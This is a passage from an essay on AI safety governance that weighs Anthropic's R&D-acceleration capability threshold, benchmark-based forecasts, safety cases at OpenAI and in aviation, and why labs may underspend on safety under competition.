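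It makes sense for the threshold to include expected progress because, if AI can speed up its own development, a company that waits to measure the speed-up may have little time left to respond. But outsiders can't check an expectation, especially when the best evidence is secret. The threshold is therefore not a well-specified milestone, since a competent judge could have estimated the acceleration at 1.4 or at 2 and reached opposite conclusions about whether the threshold had been met.

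Measuring AI on tasks with clear answers may also overstate its progress in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use AI. One forecast of the length of task AI could complete at an 80 percent success rate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The data come from companies other than Anthropic, and a gap in the level of ability doesn't show how fast ability is growing. But the gap is a reason to doubt that METR's factor of two applies to everything Anthropic's researchers do.

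The threshold is still a large improvement on AGI as a trigger. The people arguing about it agreed on what to measure and mostly disagreed about whether it was slightly above or below two. They could also separate crossing the threshold from the danger itself, as an early warning should allow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

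Developers have an incentive to announce AGI, because it attracts customers and investors, but not to announce that a model has crossed a threshold, because that brings extra duties. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't crossed a threshold. Anthropic's November announcement counts somewhat against the first prediction, although a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons not to understate its risks.

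### Asking developers to show that a system is safe

With a capability threshold, a developer can continue until someone shows that a model has reached a certain level. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the developer must present evidence and reasoning to show that its system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to industries where accidents can kill many people.

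A developer can write a safety case without deciding whether its system is AGI. But the case must state where and how people will use the system, which brings back the testing problem. It also needs a standard for "safe enough". Aircraft designers must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than one in every billion flight hours. They can support that figure with decades of data on engines and metal fatigue. AI developers have neither an agreed figure nor comparable data on how a new model will fail.

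OpenAI acknowledges much of this. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they were hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power because each level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI still wanted developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

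This could change how much a lab spends on safety, because a team that needs a convincing argument before it can release a model has to pay for the evidence. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the lab restricts the work it can measure until someone has done the work it can't measure. The effect depends on whether reviewers ever refuse, and at OpenAI they have come close. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. He added that it had asked for more information or data on many other occasions. Two requests for delay don't show that the reviews are strict enough, but they suggest that the committee can hold up a release.

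### Other explanations for low spending

People who worried about AGI also created much of the existing safety research. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone, and the people who left to found Anthropic in 2021 wanted a company more focused on safety. Ren and colleagues describe a style of research that starts from the dangers of very advanced AI and works back to experiments on current models. They distrust this approach because its intuitive arguments often led to tests whose scores tracked capability. But they note that research on supervising AI more capable than its supervisors gained most of its support at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with little interest from the wider field. Without the goal of AGI, few people would have had a reason to start that work so early.

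Companies with the same goal treat safety very differently. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, graded seven developers on safety, all of which say they are pursuing AGI or something beyond it. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while DeepSeek and Zhipu, two Chinese companies, got an F. The grades partly reflect how much each company publishes, but a gap that wide suggests that managers, laws and customers affect safety at least as much as the goal does.

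Competition could cause underinvestment in safety whatever the goal is. In the lab example, suppose the reward for safety is half the reward for capability, so safety gets 20 units. If a rival appears and the reward for being ahead doubles, the ratio falls to a quarter and safety gets 6, even though the wording of the goal hasn't changed. OpenAI similarly says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that a lab which holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants developers to agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. The proposal leaves the exact thresholds open. It also suits OpenAI's interests, because shared rules would bind its rivals too.

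Precise goals can also crowd out safety. Ford set specific targets for the Pinto's weight and price, and Ordóñez and colleagues blame those targets for the skipped safety checks. If Ford had only had a vague goal of building a great small car, its engineers might have had more time to test the fuel tank.

Waymo's example suggests that safety spending is better protected when a product has one job and its safety can be measured. Waymo has competitors and investors like any AI company, but its cars only have to drive, so it can compare their injury crashes per mile with those of human drivers. Poor safety results quickly cost Waymo money, as California's freeway ban showed. A regulator that wanted to treat a general model the same way would first have to decide what to count instead of crashes, and across how many of the model's uses.
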